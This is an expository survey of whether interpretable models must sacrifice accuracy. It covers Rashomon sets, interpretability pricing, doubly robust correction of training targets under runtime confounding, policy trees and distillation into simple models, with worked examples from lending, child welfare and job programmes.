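Random errors in the labels shrink the measured accuracy gap between classifiers. If a complex classifier is wrong on 10% of cases and a simple one on 15%, flipping each label at random with probability 0.2 raises their error rates, measured against the new labels, to 26% and 29%. The difference falls from five percentage points to three. The variance of the complex model's loss, counted as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Its measured error rate therefore varies more from sample to sample, which makes the smaller difference harder to detect.

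Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe four steps that lead from noise to simple models:

1. Label noise increases the variance of the loss.
2. Higher variance allows a larger gap between training error and true error.
3. An analyst who notices this gap when testing on held-out data switches to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is close to its best member, so an even simpler model may do as well.

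They prove the first step for several kinds of label noise. For the second, they prove that an upper bound on the gap rises, which makes a larger gap likely but not certain. The third step describes what a sensible analyst does. To illustrate it, they added noise to four data sets and chose the depth of CART trees by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held out from fitting. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased.

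The fourth step has a proof for complete decision trees with yes-or-no inputs. The Rashomon ratio is larger at depth d than at depth d + 1 if every leaf of every good tree gets clearly more training cases right than wrong, there are at least d weak inputs that cannot produce a good tree by themselves, and the number of inputs stays below a limit that rises very steeply with depth. In experiments, the ratio fell as trees grew from depth 1 to depth 7 on 14 data sets, and as linear models grew from one term to four on six data sets. In another test, Semenova and colleagues added up to 25% label noise to 12 data sets, and the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

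The ratio compares each model with the best in its own class, so a high ratio does not by itself mean that the class predicts well. A class whose only members are "always yes" and "always no" has a ratio of at least 50% on any data set. The claim that a simple class matches a complex one therefore depends on the third step, in which the analyst compares them on held-out data. The 2023 paper nevertheless concludes that it is wrong to expect black-box models to be more accurate in noisy, high-stakes domains. Its theory supports the more limited claim that noise increases the data a flexible model needs before its advantage appears. In the quadratic example, the advantage still appears, but at about 950 examples instead of 90.

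Rudin went further in 2025, writing that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the conflict between accuracy and simplicity, provided that the outcomes are noisy enough to produce many good models and that simple functions can represent the complex ones sufficiently well. The second condition means that the approximation error is small. This is plausible for many tables of human data, but an analyst has to check it for each problem. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the contrasting case of labels that follow a complicated function without noise.

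### A short formula that is hard to find

A good readable model can exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with 3-term DNF formulas, which join three lists of conditions with "or". For example, a lender might refuse applicants with (high debt and no savings) or (late payments and a new account) or (no job and no guarantor). Suppose some formula of this kind classifies every applicant correctly, so the approximation error is zero.

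The lender needs little data to identify such a formula. With n yes-or-no inputs, each list can include an input, include its negation or leave it out, so there are at most 3³ⁿ formulas, and the number of examples required grows only in proportion to n. The difficulty is computational, because no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn an accurate formula of this form unless RP = NP. That equality would give fast randomised algorithms for a large family of hard search problems, and most computer scientists believe it is false.

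The problem becomes tractable if the lender accepts a longer formula. By the rules of logic,

(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)

is equivalent to eight clauses joined by "and", starting with (a or c or e) and (a or c or f). Each clause takes one condition from each list. With n inputs and their negations there are (2n)³ possible clauses, or 64,000 for 20 inputs. The lender can start with all of them and delete every clause that is false for some applicant who should be refused. The remaining clauses, joined by "and", classify all the training cases correctly, and finding them takes only polynomial time.

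The resulting formula may contain thousands of clauses, so it is no longer readable. It also needs more data, because the number of examples required grows like n³ instead of n, where n is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, that is 8,000 against 20, ignoring constants. The readable form needs less data but far more computation. A lender with limited computing time could end up with a readable model that is less accurate than the long formula, even though a perfect short formula exists.

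This is a worst-case result, and many practical searches succeed. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse tree, rule list or scoring system can also be intractable in the worst case, but Rudin reports that modern algorithms find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets. Still, Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT, an algorithm that optimises a sparse tree as a whole, took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree fitting.

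An analyst can get some idea beforehand of whether searching for a good simple model is worthwhile. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb from Semenova's work, which is to run several standard methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, and compare their scores. Similar scores tend to go with a large Rashomon set, which makes a good simple model more likely, though this correlation may not hold for a particular data set.

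### Putting a price on interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) measure how much error an analyst must accept at each level of interpretability, whereas the theories above treat a model as either interpretable or not, or compare two classes. They describe a model as the result of a series of small steps, each of which a reader can follow. A step changes one coefficient in a linear model or adds one split to a tree. The simplest measure of complexity is the number of steps. With that measure, the price of interpretability is a curve showing the lowest error achievable for each number of steps.

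Two models with the same number of steps can differ in how easily a person can follow them. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to predict a child's age from height and weight, both on standardised scales. The best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If a teacher introduces height first, the intermediate model has an error of 1.13. If weight comes first, the intermediate model predicts that heavier children are younger, and its error is 4.74. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore define a second measure that adds up the errors along the path:

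γ × (error after step 1) + γ² × (error after step 2) + …

The analyst chooses this weight γ, which is unrelated to the error margin in the Rashomon theorems. A very large γ favours the fewest steps, and a very small γ favours paths on which each step is as accurate as possible. For the children's ages, choosing the most accurate first step reduces that step's error to 0.42, but the two-step model then has an error of 0.39. Requiring a good intermediate model adds 0.14 to the final error.

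They also applied the method to average test scores in Californian schools, starting from a model that used only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Its error was 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model with all ten inputs. Four steps reduced the error to 0.097, removing over 90% of the difference. The steps added the district's average income, reduced the weight on subsidised lunches, and then added the share of English learners and the spending per pupil.

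This price differs from the accuracy cost in two ways. In the school example, it is measured against the best linear model, so it leaves out any error caused by the linear form itself. The curve also shows the lowest error on the available data, which can't rise when the analyst allows more steps, so it misses the gains on new cases that a simpler model can bring by reducing estimation error. An average price can also hide losses concentrated in a small share of cases. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donor kidneys, 14.2% of the organs accounted for about two-thirds of the extra cost of using interpretable rules instead of boosted trees.

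### How large a readable model has to be

A tree of unlimited depth can approximate almost any function, but nobody can read it. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies how deep a tree must be to approximate a yes-or-no target without noise, when the question at each fork comes from a given family of simple questions. Depth is the largest number of questions on any path.

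Suppose a decision tree must predict whether a point lies inside a disk of radius 1. If the tree can split only on the horizontal coordinate, it cannot separate two points that lie one above the other. For some distributions of points, its error stays large at any depth.

If each split can use any straight line, then for any given population some tree reaches any desired accuracy. But no single depth is enough for all populations, because the tree needs more and more splits as the points concentrate near the edge of the disk.

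If, however, no points lie in a narrow band just outside the disk, a polygon with its sides inside the band separates the two groups perfectly, whatever the population. Eight sides are enough for a band of width 0.1, so a tree of depth eight can separate the groups by testing one side at a time. A band of width 0.01 requires 23 sides.

Bressan and colleagues prove that if the family of questions has a finite VC dimension, every target falls into one of three cases. Either some accuracy is out of reach, any accuracy is reachable but no depth limit can be set from the accuracy alone, or one fixed depth is enough for every population and every accuracy. There is no intermediate case in which the required depth rises at a predictable rate as the user demands more accuracy.

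The proof uses an idea from boosting. Suppose that in every population some tree of depth d does better than a coin flip by a fixed margin. A majority vote among a limited number of such trees can then classify any finite set of points correctly. Placing the trees one below another produces a single tree that computes the vote, and its depth does not depend on the population. This tree may still be far too deep to read, since a vote among 50 trees of depth three gives a tree of depth 150. The theory also leaves open how much data and computation finding the tree takes.

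Papers from June 2026 still disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is fundamental. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) holds that interpretable models are fundamentally limited in expressivity, the range of functions that a class can represent. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and derives conditions under which a model can be both interpretable and fully expressive. It defines interpretability relative to a user with a formal language and limited computation. The two positions are easier to reconcile for a single prediction task. Restricting the predictor to a narrow class introduces approximation error only if the regression function lies outside that class. A fully expressive class helps the user only if the model the task requires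 is small enough to read.

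## Can a flexible first stage correct the training target of a simple final model?

A simple model can predict poorly, regardless of its form, when the outcomes available for training differ from those it has to predict. A lender, for example, sees defaults only among the applicants it approved. A flexible first stage can correct for this difference and give the simple model a better training target, but it does not remove the simple class's approximation error.

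### Outcomes seen only under past decisions

Suppose the lender wants a short formula for the risk that an applicant would default if approved. In the past, loan officers relied on the application form and an interview. The interview notes are on file, but the formula cannot take free text as input. Among 100 applicants with identical forms, the notes show that 50 have a steady income and 50 do not.

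| | Steady income | Unsteady income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of approval | 80% | 20% |
| Default rate if approved | 10% | 30% |
| Approved applicants | 40 | 10 |
| Defaults among them | 4 | 3 |

If the lender approved all 100, 20 would default, so the right prediction for this form is 20%. Of the 50 the officers approved, only 7 defaulted, or 14%.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) named this problem in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. A confounder is a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Under runtime confounding, the training records include all the confounders, but the deployed model cannot use some of them. The information may arrive too late, or the law may forbid its use, as with race. An interpretability requirement can also rule it out. In their example, a university wants an interpretable model for deciding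 which students need extra support. Notes from meetings with advisers help predict both who gets support and who graduates, but the university may allow only structured inputs such as grades.

Let V stand for the inputs that the deployed model may use, Z for the hidden ones, A for the past decision, and Yᵃ for the outcome that a case would have under decision a, here approval. The method involves three functions:

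- The target, ν(v) = E[Yᵃ | V = v], is the average outcome if every case with inputs v received decision a.
- The outcome regression, μ(v, z) = E[Yᵃ | V = v, Z = z], is the same average among cases that also share the hidden factors z.
- The propensity score, π(v, z) = P(A = a | V = v, Z = z), is the probability that past decision-makers chose a for such a case.

In the example, μ is 10% or 30%, π is 80% or 20%, and ν is 20%. The target ν is the best prediction from V under squared error, so it takes the place of the regression function in this problem.

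Recovering ν requires two main assumptions. The first is that V and Z together include every factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the data. If officers also reacted to an applicant's manner and left no record of it, none of the methods below will recover ν correctly. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of receiving decision a. If the officers had never approved anyone with an unsteady income, the records would contain no evidence for the 30%.

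Using a model at a new site requires a further assumption. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, assume that V accounts for all systematic differences in Yᵃ between the training population and the new one. This is plausible when one institution merely collects fewer inputs on later cases, but much less plausible when a hospital borrows a model from another city.

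### Three ways to train the final model

The standard practice is to regress outcomes on V using only the cases that received decision a. Coston and colleagues call this treatment-conditional regression. For the form in the example, it converges to 14%, because the approved applicants are a favourable selection. More data would not help, and neither would a more flexible model, since a neural network trained on the same approved applicants and inputs would also learn 14%. Guessing the hidden factor from V doesn't help either, because the guess adds no information to V. The bias is most dangerous where past decision-makers were good at spotting risk, because the cases they left untreated then look safer than they were.

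The plug-in method adds a first stage:

1. Among the approved applicants, fit a flexible model of default that uses both V and Z. This gives an estimate μ̂ of the outcome regression.
2. Compute μ̂ for every applicant, including those whom the officers refused.
3. Regress these computed values on V, using the simple class.

The computed value is called a pseudo-outcome because it replaces the observed outcome as the training target. In the example, half of the applicants get a pseudo-outcome of 10% and half get 30%, so the final model learns 20%. The plug-in method's weakness is that any error in μ̂ carries over directly into the target. Only 10 approved applicants had an unsteady income, so the first stage could estimate that group's default rate at 20% instead of 30%. The final model would then learn 15%, which is almost as bad as the result of the standard practice.

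The doubly robust method also estimates the propensity score, by fitting a model of the officers' decisions to all applicants. Its pseudo-outcome is

μ̂(V, Z) + [1{A = a} / π̂(V, Z)] × (Y − μ̂(V, Z)),

where 1{A = a} equals 1 for cases that received decision a and 0 for the rest. A refused applicant's pseudo-outcome is just the first-stage prediction. For an approved applicant, the formula adds the error of that prediction, divided by the chance of approval. An approved applicant with an unsteady income counts five times, because officers approved only one in five such people.

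Suppose again that μ̂ is 0.2 for applicants with an unsteady income, when the true value is 0.3, and that π̂ is correct at 0.2. The pseudo-outcome is then 0.2 for a refused applicant, 4.2 for an approved applicant who defaults and −0.8 for one who repays. Out of 100 such applicants, 80 would be refused, 6 would be approved and default, and 14 would be approved and repay. The average pseudo-outcome is (80 × 0.2 + 6 × 4.2 − 14 × 0.8)/100 = 0.3, so the correction has removed the error in μ̂.

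Individual values such as 4.2 and −0.8 are not probabilities, so the final stage needs a learner that accepts any number as a target. A rule-list algorithm designed for yes-or-no labels would have to be adapted. Small propensities also make the values more extreme, so the corrected target can be much noisier than the original outcomes.

### Why the first-stage errors multiply

For cases that share the same v and z, the average pseudo-outcome differs from the true μ by

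(μ̂ − μ) × (π̂ − π) / π̂.

This difference is zero if either first-stage model is right, hence the name "doubly robust". If both are wrong, their errors multiply. With μ̂ at 20% instead of 30% and π̂ at 25% instead of 20%, the difference is −0.10 × 0.05/0.25 = −0.02, so the result is two percentage points too low. Only half of the applicants have an unsteady income, so the final model learns 19%, compared with 15% under the plug-in method.

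The final model sees only V, so what matters is the average of this expression over the hidden factors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Dividing by π̂ adds only a constant factor, provided that π̂ stays above some positive level. Squaring the result gives the main part of the bound that Coston and colleagues prove:

error of the final model ≲ error of the oracle + (mean squared error of π̂) × (mean squared error of μ̂).

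The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant". The oracle is the same final-stage learner trained on the true Yᵃ of every case. The second term in the corresponding bound for the plug-in method is the mean squared error of μ̂ alone. If both first-stage models have a mean squared error of 0.01, that term is 0.01 for the plug-in method and 0.0001 for the doubly robust method. But the constants can be large. If the estimated propensities go as low as 0.2, the constant factor may be as high as 25, which would raise 0.0001 to 0.0025.

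The oracle is also restricted to the simple class. If that class does not contain ν, the oracle's error includes the approximation error, which even a perfect first stage does not reduce.

In *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019), Foster and Syrgkanis prove a more general result for training objectives that barely change when the first-stage estimates are slightly off. For well-behaved objectives of this kind, a first-stage error of size R adds only about R⁴ to the final model's excess error, so an R of 0.1 again adds about 0.0001. Their guarantees also hold when the final model class is misspecified.

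These results depend on using separate data for the two stages. A flexible model partly memorises the outcomes it trains on, so its errors on those cases are too small to provide the intended correction, as Rodriguez, Lehmann and Diaz-Ordaz (2026) explain in *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial*. Coston and colleagues split the data into three parts and fit μ̂ on one, π̂ on another and the final model on the third. They then rotate the parts and average the three final models.

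Averaging suits linear formulas because the result is still a linear formula, but the average of three small trees is usually a larger tree. Rodriguez and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each case's pseudo-outcome with models trained on the other cases, pooling all the pseudo-outcomes and fitting a single final model. Their method extends a clinical trial's results to a wider population, so it needs an additional first-stage model to estimate the chance that a patient joins the trial. They applied it to a heart surgery trial, with a final model that uses only two inputs: whether the patient has had a heart attack and the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

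The corrections do not always reduce the final model's error. When Coston and colleagues used random forests at every stage of a simulation, the standard practice had the lowest error under mild confounding and matched the doubly robust method under heavier confounding. It also did better than both corrected methods when the deployed model could use only a few inputs. Random forests estimated the first-stage functions poorly in that setting, and the resulting error was larger than the bias that the correction removed.

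### A simulation with a linear final stage

Coston and colleagues also tested what happens when interpretability forces the final model into the wrong form. They drew 200 independent inputs from the standard normal distribution. The target was built from twelve of them:

ν(V) = (V₁ + V₁²) + (V₂ − V₂²) + … + (V₁₁ + V₁₁²) + (V₁₂ − V₁₂²).

Twenty hidden factors also affected the outcome and the decision. The first stage could use the inputs, their squares and the hidden factors, while the final stage could use only the 200 inputs. Both stages used the LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The sample size was 3,000.

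| Method | Error with a correctly specified final stage | Error with a linear final stage | Part of the linear error above 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 16.64 | 35.52 | 11.52 |
| Plug-in | 12.32 | 32.09 | 8.09 |
| Doubly robust | 11.10 | 31.33 | 7.33 |

The errors are mean squared differences between prediction and target, so they contain no outcome noise. The 24 in the last column follows from the set-up. The six positive and six negative squares cancel on average, so the best linear formula is V₁ + … + V₁₂. As in the quadratic example, each square has a variance of 2 that no linear formula can predict. The twelve squares are independent, so their variances add, and the formula's mean squared error is 12 × 2 = 24.

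A better first stage can therefore reduce only the part of the error above 24. Switching from the standard practice to the doubly robust method removes 36% of that part, close to the 33% it removes when the final stage is correctly specified, but only 12% of the total error. With unlimited data, the errors of both corrected methods would approach 24.

The target has a variance of 36, which is also the error of predicting zero for every case. The linear model trained by the standard practice was barely better than that constant prediction, and the one trained by the doubly robust method explained 13% of the variance. The best linear model would explain a third, and a GAM could represent the target exactly. In this simulation, relaxing the model class slightly, from linear models to GAMs, would improve accuracy more than any improvement in the training target, as long as estimating the GAM's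 curves did not add too much error.

### The child welfare hotline

The same article applies the three methods to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which allegations the county should investigate. The model predicts whether the county would offer the family services if it investigated, an outcome the county observes only after an investigation. The deployed model could use administrative records but not race or the content of the call. Coston and colleagues excluded the content of the call partly because the county's software could not process it in time and partly because the model had to be interpretable.

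Their first stage used random forests with 500 trees, which could use race and the allegations, and their final stage was a LASSO. They trained on about 27,000 children and tested on 50,000, keeping siblings in the same group.

Testing had the same problem as training, because the outcome was missing for every call the county did not investigate. The researchers estimated each model's error with a doubly robust formula that uses the squared error in place of the outcome. In a simulation where they knew the truth, this procedure identified the best of the three methods in 81 of 100 runs.

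On the hotline data, the estimated mean squared error was 0.290 for the standard practice, 0.249 for the plug-in method and 0.248 for the doubly robust method. The confidence intervals of the two corrected methods overlap almost completely, so most of the gain came from using the hidden factors in training and little from the propensity correction. A fourth model, which imitated the call workers' past decisions, had an error of 0.321 even though it could use race and the allegations.

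All three methods end in a LASSO, so the drop from 0.290 to 0.248 does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model. Measuring that loss would require comparing the LASSO with a flexible final stage, such as a random forest, trained on the same pseudo-outcomes and the same permitted inputs.

The correction repaired a badly biased model but did not make it accurate. If the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, predicting 0.5 for every family gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The standard model's error was higher than this, and the corrected models' errors were close to 0.25. The corrected models may still rank families usefully, which squared error does not directly measure.

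### Linear summaries of treatment effects

Analysts often want to know how much a treatment changes the outcome, and for whom. The pseudo-outcome for this question is the doubly robust value under treatment minus the doubly robust value without it. Chernozhukov and Semenova (2017), in *Simultaneous Inference for Best Linear Predictor of the Conditional Average Treatment Effect*, compute it with flexible first-stage models and then regress it on a short list of terms by ordinary least squares. (Vira Semenova, an econometrician, is not the Semenova of the Rashomon theorems.)

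Their estimate converges to what they call a pseudo-target, the linear formula closest to the true effect function. With d terms and N cases, the error is of the order √(d/N) plus a separate amount for misspecification. The first-stage error has to shrink only slightly faster than N^(−1/4), a slow rate that forests and neural networks can reach under suitable conditions.

The method also gives confidence bands, which cover the pseudo-target in large samples. They cover the true effect only if the misspecification is small. Suppose a training course raises income by one unit for people whose two characteristics, each coded ±1, match, and lowers it by one unit for everyone else. If the characteristics are independent and balanced, the best linear summary of the effect is zero for everyone. In a large sample, the method would put a narrow band around zero, and a reader might conclude that the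 course does nothing, although it changes every participant's income.

The pseudo-outcome approach works for averages because the size-weighted average of subgroup averages is the overall average. Quantiles lack this property, so Barnatchez and colleagues replace the plug-in step with a weighted training objective when they predict a range of outcomes instead of a single number.

The correction also applies when the deployed model is complex. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, consider a medical chatbot that is trained on full clinical records but later receives only a patient's description of symptoms. They use a language model to write such a description for each training record, then regress the doubly robust pseudo-outcome on the text. This problem has the same structure as the lender's, with the patient's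 text as V and the clinical record containing the confounders.

### Small trees that assign treatments

A small tree used as a decision rule for treatment only has to get the sign of each person's net benefit right. Even large errors in the size of the benefit do no harm if the sign is correct, and a wrong decision does little harm when the benefit is close to zero.

Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, use this fact to learn treatment rules from a restricted class. Let r(x) be 1 if the rule treats a person with inputs x and 0 otherwise, and let Γᵢ be the doubly robust estimate of person i's benefit, net of cost. Their method picks the rule in the class that maximises the average of

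(2r(Xᵢ) − 1) × Γᵢ.

Each person's score Γᵢ is added if the rule treats them and subtracted if it does not. Maximizing the total is equivalent to weighted classification, with the sign of Γᵢ as the label and its absolute value as the weight, so algorithms for finding good classification trees can also solve it. Athey and Wager prove that the learned rule falls short of the best rule in the class by an amount of order √(VC dimension/n). The guarantee doesn't cover the gap between the best rule in the class and the best rule of any form.

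They tested the method on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with data on 19,170 people from four counties. Each county had assigned people to the programme at random but with different probabilities, so pooling the counties without recording who came from where creates confounding. A simple comparison of average quarterly incomes gave an estimated effect of $208. Adjusting with random forests lowered the estimate to $141, close to the $146 that Athey and Wager obtained from the true assignment probabilities.

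White registrants had a higher chance of entering the programme and also earned more without it. Athey and Wager therefore let the first-stage forests use race and gender but kept both out of the trees. They charged a cost of $140 a quarter for each participant, so that treating everyone would bring almost no net gain. The improvement over random assignment was as follows, with incomes in thousands of dollars a quarter:

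| Rule | Estimated improvement | Improvement using the true assignment probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted causal forest | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| Tree of depth 2, doubly robust scores | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| Tree of depth 1, doubly robust scores | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| Tree of depth 2, propensity weighting only | 0.073 | 0.055 |

Unlike the child welfare study, this comparison includes an unrestricted model. The tree with two levels of questions (depth 2) matched the forest, and the tree with a single question did worse. The two depth-2 trees differ only in the scores used to train them, and the doubly robust scores gave the better result. However, each figure has a standard error of almost 0.03, about as large as the differences, so the deeper tree could still be moderately worse than the forest.

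Athey and Wager simulated an effect for which no depth-2 tree can represent the best rule. As the sample grew, the learned trees approached the best depth-2 tree but could not surpass it. In another simulation, the treatment helped exactly when two inputs had the same sign, a rule that a depth-2 tree can represent. The learned trees improved sharply between 2,000 and 4,000 cases, once there was enough data to place the splits correctly.

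CART could miss such a rule, but current software searches over whole trees. *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees* (2025) describes a program that takes scores from a causal forest and finds the best tree of a given depth. In every simulation, its trees earned the same reward as those from an older exact program, so the two programs differed only in running time.

Later studies also quantify the loss from the restriction. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025) reports the estimated gain from assigning people to a training programme that costs $774 per person. A linear rule gained $533 and a nonlinear rule $566, a difference of 6%. But treating everyone gained $473, so the linear rule achieved only about two thirds of the nonlinear rule's improvement over treating everyone.

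Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, studied how to assign 64,262 unemployed people in Switzerland to courses and job-search programmes. Their outcome models used gender and nationality, but they wanted assignments that did not depend on either. They replaced each input to the decision tree that makes the assignments with the person's rank within their own gender and nationality group. They then converted the tree's cut-offs back into the original units, such as years of age, which gave each group its own readable tree. They found that requiring interpretability and fairness reduced average employment relatively little. The fairness requirement moved people between programmes, with gains for some and losses for others, mainly among those already in a weak position in the labour market.

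## Can a simple model learn from a complex one?

In distillation, a simple model (the student) trains on the predictions of a complex one (the teacher) instead of on the recorded outcomes. A lender could fit a large network to its 10,000 loans and then fit a scoring system to the risks the network predicts. These scores can be more accurate than scores fitted to the defaults, because the student may get closer to the best model in its class. To do better than that model, the lender has to enlarge the class, for instance by adding features a complex model has found.

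### The limit on what a teacher can add

If the teacher is perfect, its predictions equal the regression function m, and a student h trained on them minimises E[(m − h)²]. Least squares on the recorded outcomes converges to the model that minimises the same quantity, so both kinds of training lead to the same model. For the curve x + 0.5x² and a straight-line student, that model is 0.5 + x.

A teacher that uses extra inputs does not change this limit unless the recorded outcomes are a biased sample, as with a lender that sees defaults only among approved applicants. The choice of loss can change it slightly. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a common classification loss that squares the difference between the student's score and the logarithm of the teacher's probability. This loss weighs errors differently from logistic regression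 on the labels, so if no model in the student's class matches the true probabilities, the two methods may choose different models from that class. The paper defines the goal of distillation as finding the best student in its class, and it treats the teacher's probabilities as an estimate of the true ones.

### Less noisy targets and more inputs

An applicant's recorded outcome is 1 for default or 0 for no default, even if the true risk for such applicants is 15%. A perfect teacher model would supply 0.15 for each of them, which would remove the noise from the training target. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues with observing that training on true probabilities has lower variance than training on labels.

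A teacher can also label inputs that have no recorded outcomes. The table gives the excess error of a straight line in the quadratic example, with standard normal inputs and a noise variance of 1. The formulas are leading-order approximations.

| Training target for the line | Excess error | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| n recorded outcomes | 0.5 + 5/n | 0.55 |
| Perfect teacher, same n inputs | 0.5 + 3/n | 0.53 |
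| Quadratic teacher fitted to the n outcomes, same inputs | 0.5 + 5/n | 0.55 |
| Quadratic teacher fitted to the n outcomes, unlimited new inputs | 0.5 + 2/n | 0.52 |
| Perfect teacher, unlimited inputs | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A perfect teacher removes the 2/n term due to noise, and unlimited inputs remove the 3/n term due to which inputs were sampled.

Distillation can also make no difference, as the third row shows. When least squares fits a quadratic, the residuals on the training cases are exactly uncorrelated with x, so a line fitted to the quadratic's predictions for those cases has the same coefficients as a line fitted to the outcomes. For distillation to help, the teacher has to add something, such as labels for new inputs, knowledge from pretraining or a useful form of shrinkage. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) cites work by Das and Sanghavi on ridge regression,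 which shrinks weights towards zero. They found conditions under which a student of the same form as its teacher becomes more accurate by training on a mixture of labels and teacher predictions.

A student model needs good probabilities from its teacher, so the most accurate classifier is not always the best teacher, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out. For applicants with a 15% default rate, a teacher that predicts 1% and one that predicts 16% both give the label "repay" and so have the same misclassification rate, but the second is a much better teacher because its estimate is nearly right. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) likewise finds that students reach higher and steadier accuracy when the teacher's probabilities are closer to the true ones.

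Dao and colleagues prove that either an overfitted or an underfitted teacher can make the student less accurate. An overfitted teacher brings noise back into the targets. The remedy for overfitting is cross-fitting, which takes each case's target from a teacher trained on other cases.

An underfitted teacher passes its bias to the student. In one example from Dao and colleagues, the teacher divides every probability by 1 + λ, where λ is roughly n^(−1/4), so at 10,000 cases its probabilities are about 9% too low. The student's squared error is of order 1/√n, or 0.01, and correcting the bias reduces it to order 1/n, or 0.0001. The correction adds (y − p)/p to the logarithm of the teacher's probability p, where y is the recorded label. If p is 0.01 and the applicant defaults, it adds 99. Corrections this large increase the variance, so Dao and colleagues use a weaker version to limit it. On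 five tabular data sets, cross-fitting and correction together improved the student's AUC by up to 4% over ordinary distillation.

### Imitation for reading and imitation for speed

In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik used an algorithm called Trepan to extract a readable decision tree that imitates a trained neural network. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data deep in the tree, because every split divides the remaining cases. Trepan generates artificial inputs that satisfy the conditions along a path and uses the network to label them, so it has enough cases to choose the next split.

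Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used the same idea in 2006 for what they called model compression. They labeled synthetic cases with a large ensemble and then trained one neural network on those cases. The network was much smaller and faster than the ensemble, but it was still a black box.

Artificial inputs used to train a simple model need to resemble the cases it will be used on, because the best simple model depends on the distribution of the inputs even when every label is correct.

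Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, distil tabular foundation models into boosted trees, because a fraud check may need an answer within two milliseconds. On 153 classification data sets, the boosted-tree program XGBoost had a mean AUC of 0.872 when trained on the labels and 0.882 when distilled from the foundation model TabICLv2, which itself scored 0.908. Both versions of XGBoost used up to 300 trees of depth six, so distillation closed just over a quarter of the gap to the teacher without changing the form of the student. The student took 1.9 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, while the teacher took 151 on a graphics processor. However, the student is still a black box, with up to 19,200 leaves.

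Foundation models need special care as teachers because they receive the training labels as part of their input. When such a model predicts a case that is already in its input, it can put more than 99.9% of the probability on the recorded label. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and label each part with a teacher given only the other four.

Even with this precaution, the benefit varied. The student beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, by an average of 0.011 on data sets with at most 21 inputs and 0.001 on those with more. On a data set about internet advertisements with 1,558 inputs, the teacher scored 0.972, CatBoost 0.978 and the student 0.950. In a separate test on five small data sets, a neural-network student had an AUC of 0.863 when it trained on recorded labels alone and 0.829 when it also used the teacher's probabilities. Adding the teacher's probabilities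 can therefore reduce accuracy, at least with the settings used here.

Pretraining can also produce a readable model without imitating a complex one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes a table and returns the curves of a GAM in one pass. Pretraining may reduce estimation error on small tables, but the GAM it returns still has the usual approximation error.

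### Rules and thresholds taken from trees

An analyst can reduce approximation error by turning patterns found by trees into new inputs for a linear model. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, starts with an ensemble of trees. Every path from the top of a tree to a lower node becomes a yes-or-no feature, such as "debt ratio above 40% and more than two late payments". A linear model with a LASSO penalty then selects among these features and weights the ones it keeps. A hundred trees with eight leaves each produce 1,400 candidate rules, so whether the result is readable depends on how many the model keeps.

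Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR) uses only very small trees. As Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe it, the method has two steps:

1. For each input, fit a tree with one split and record whether a case lies above the threshold. For each pair of inputs, fit a tree with two splits and record whether a case lies below the first threshold and above the second.
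2. Put the original inputs and all these yes-or-no features into a logistic regression with a penalty that removes most of them.

A single pair feature can remove a large approximation error. Take the outcome x₁x₂, where each input is +1 or −1. Let a₁ equal 1 if x₁ is +1, let a₂ equal 1 if x₂ is +1, and let b equal 1 if x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1. Each feature is otherwise 0. Then

x₁x₂ = 1 − 2a₁ + 2a₂ − 4b.

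This formula is linear in the new features and has no error, whereas no additive model in the original inputs does better than predicting zero. But the formula is hard to read, because a reader has to combine three weights to see that the outcome depends only on whether the two inputs agree.

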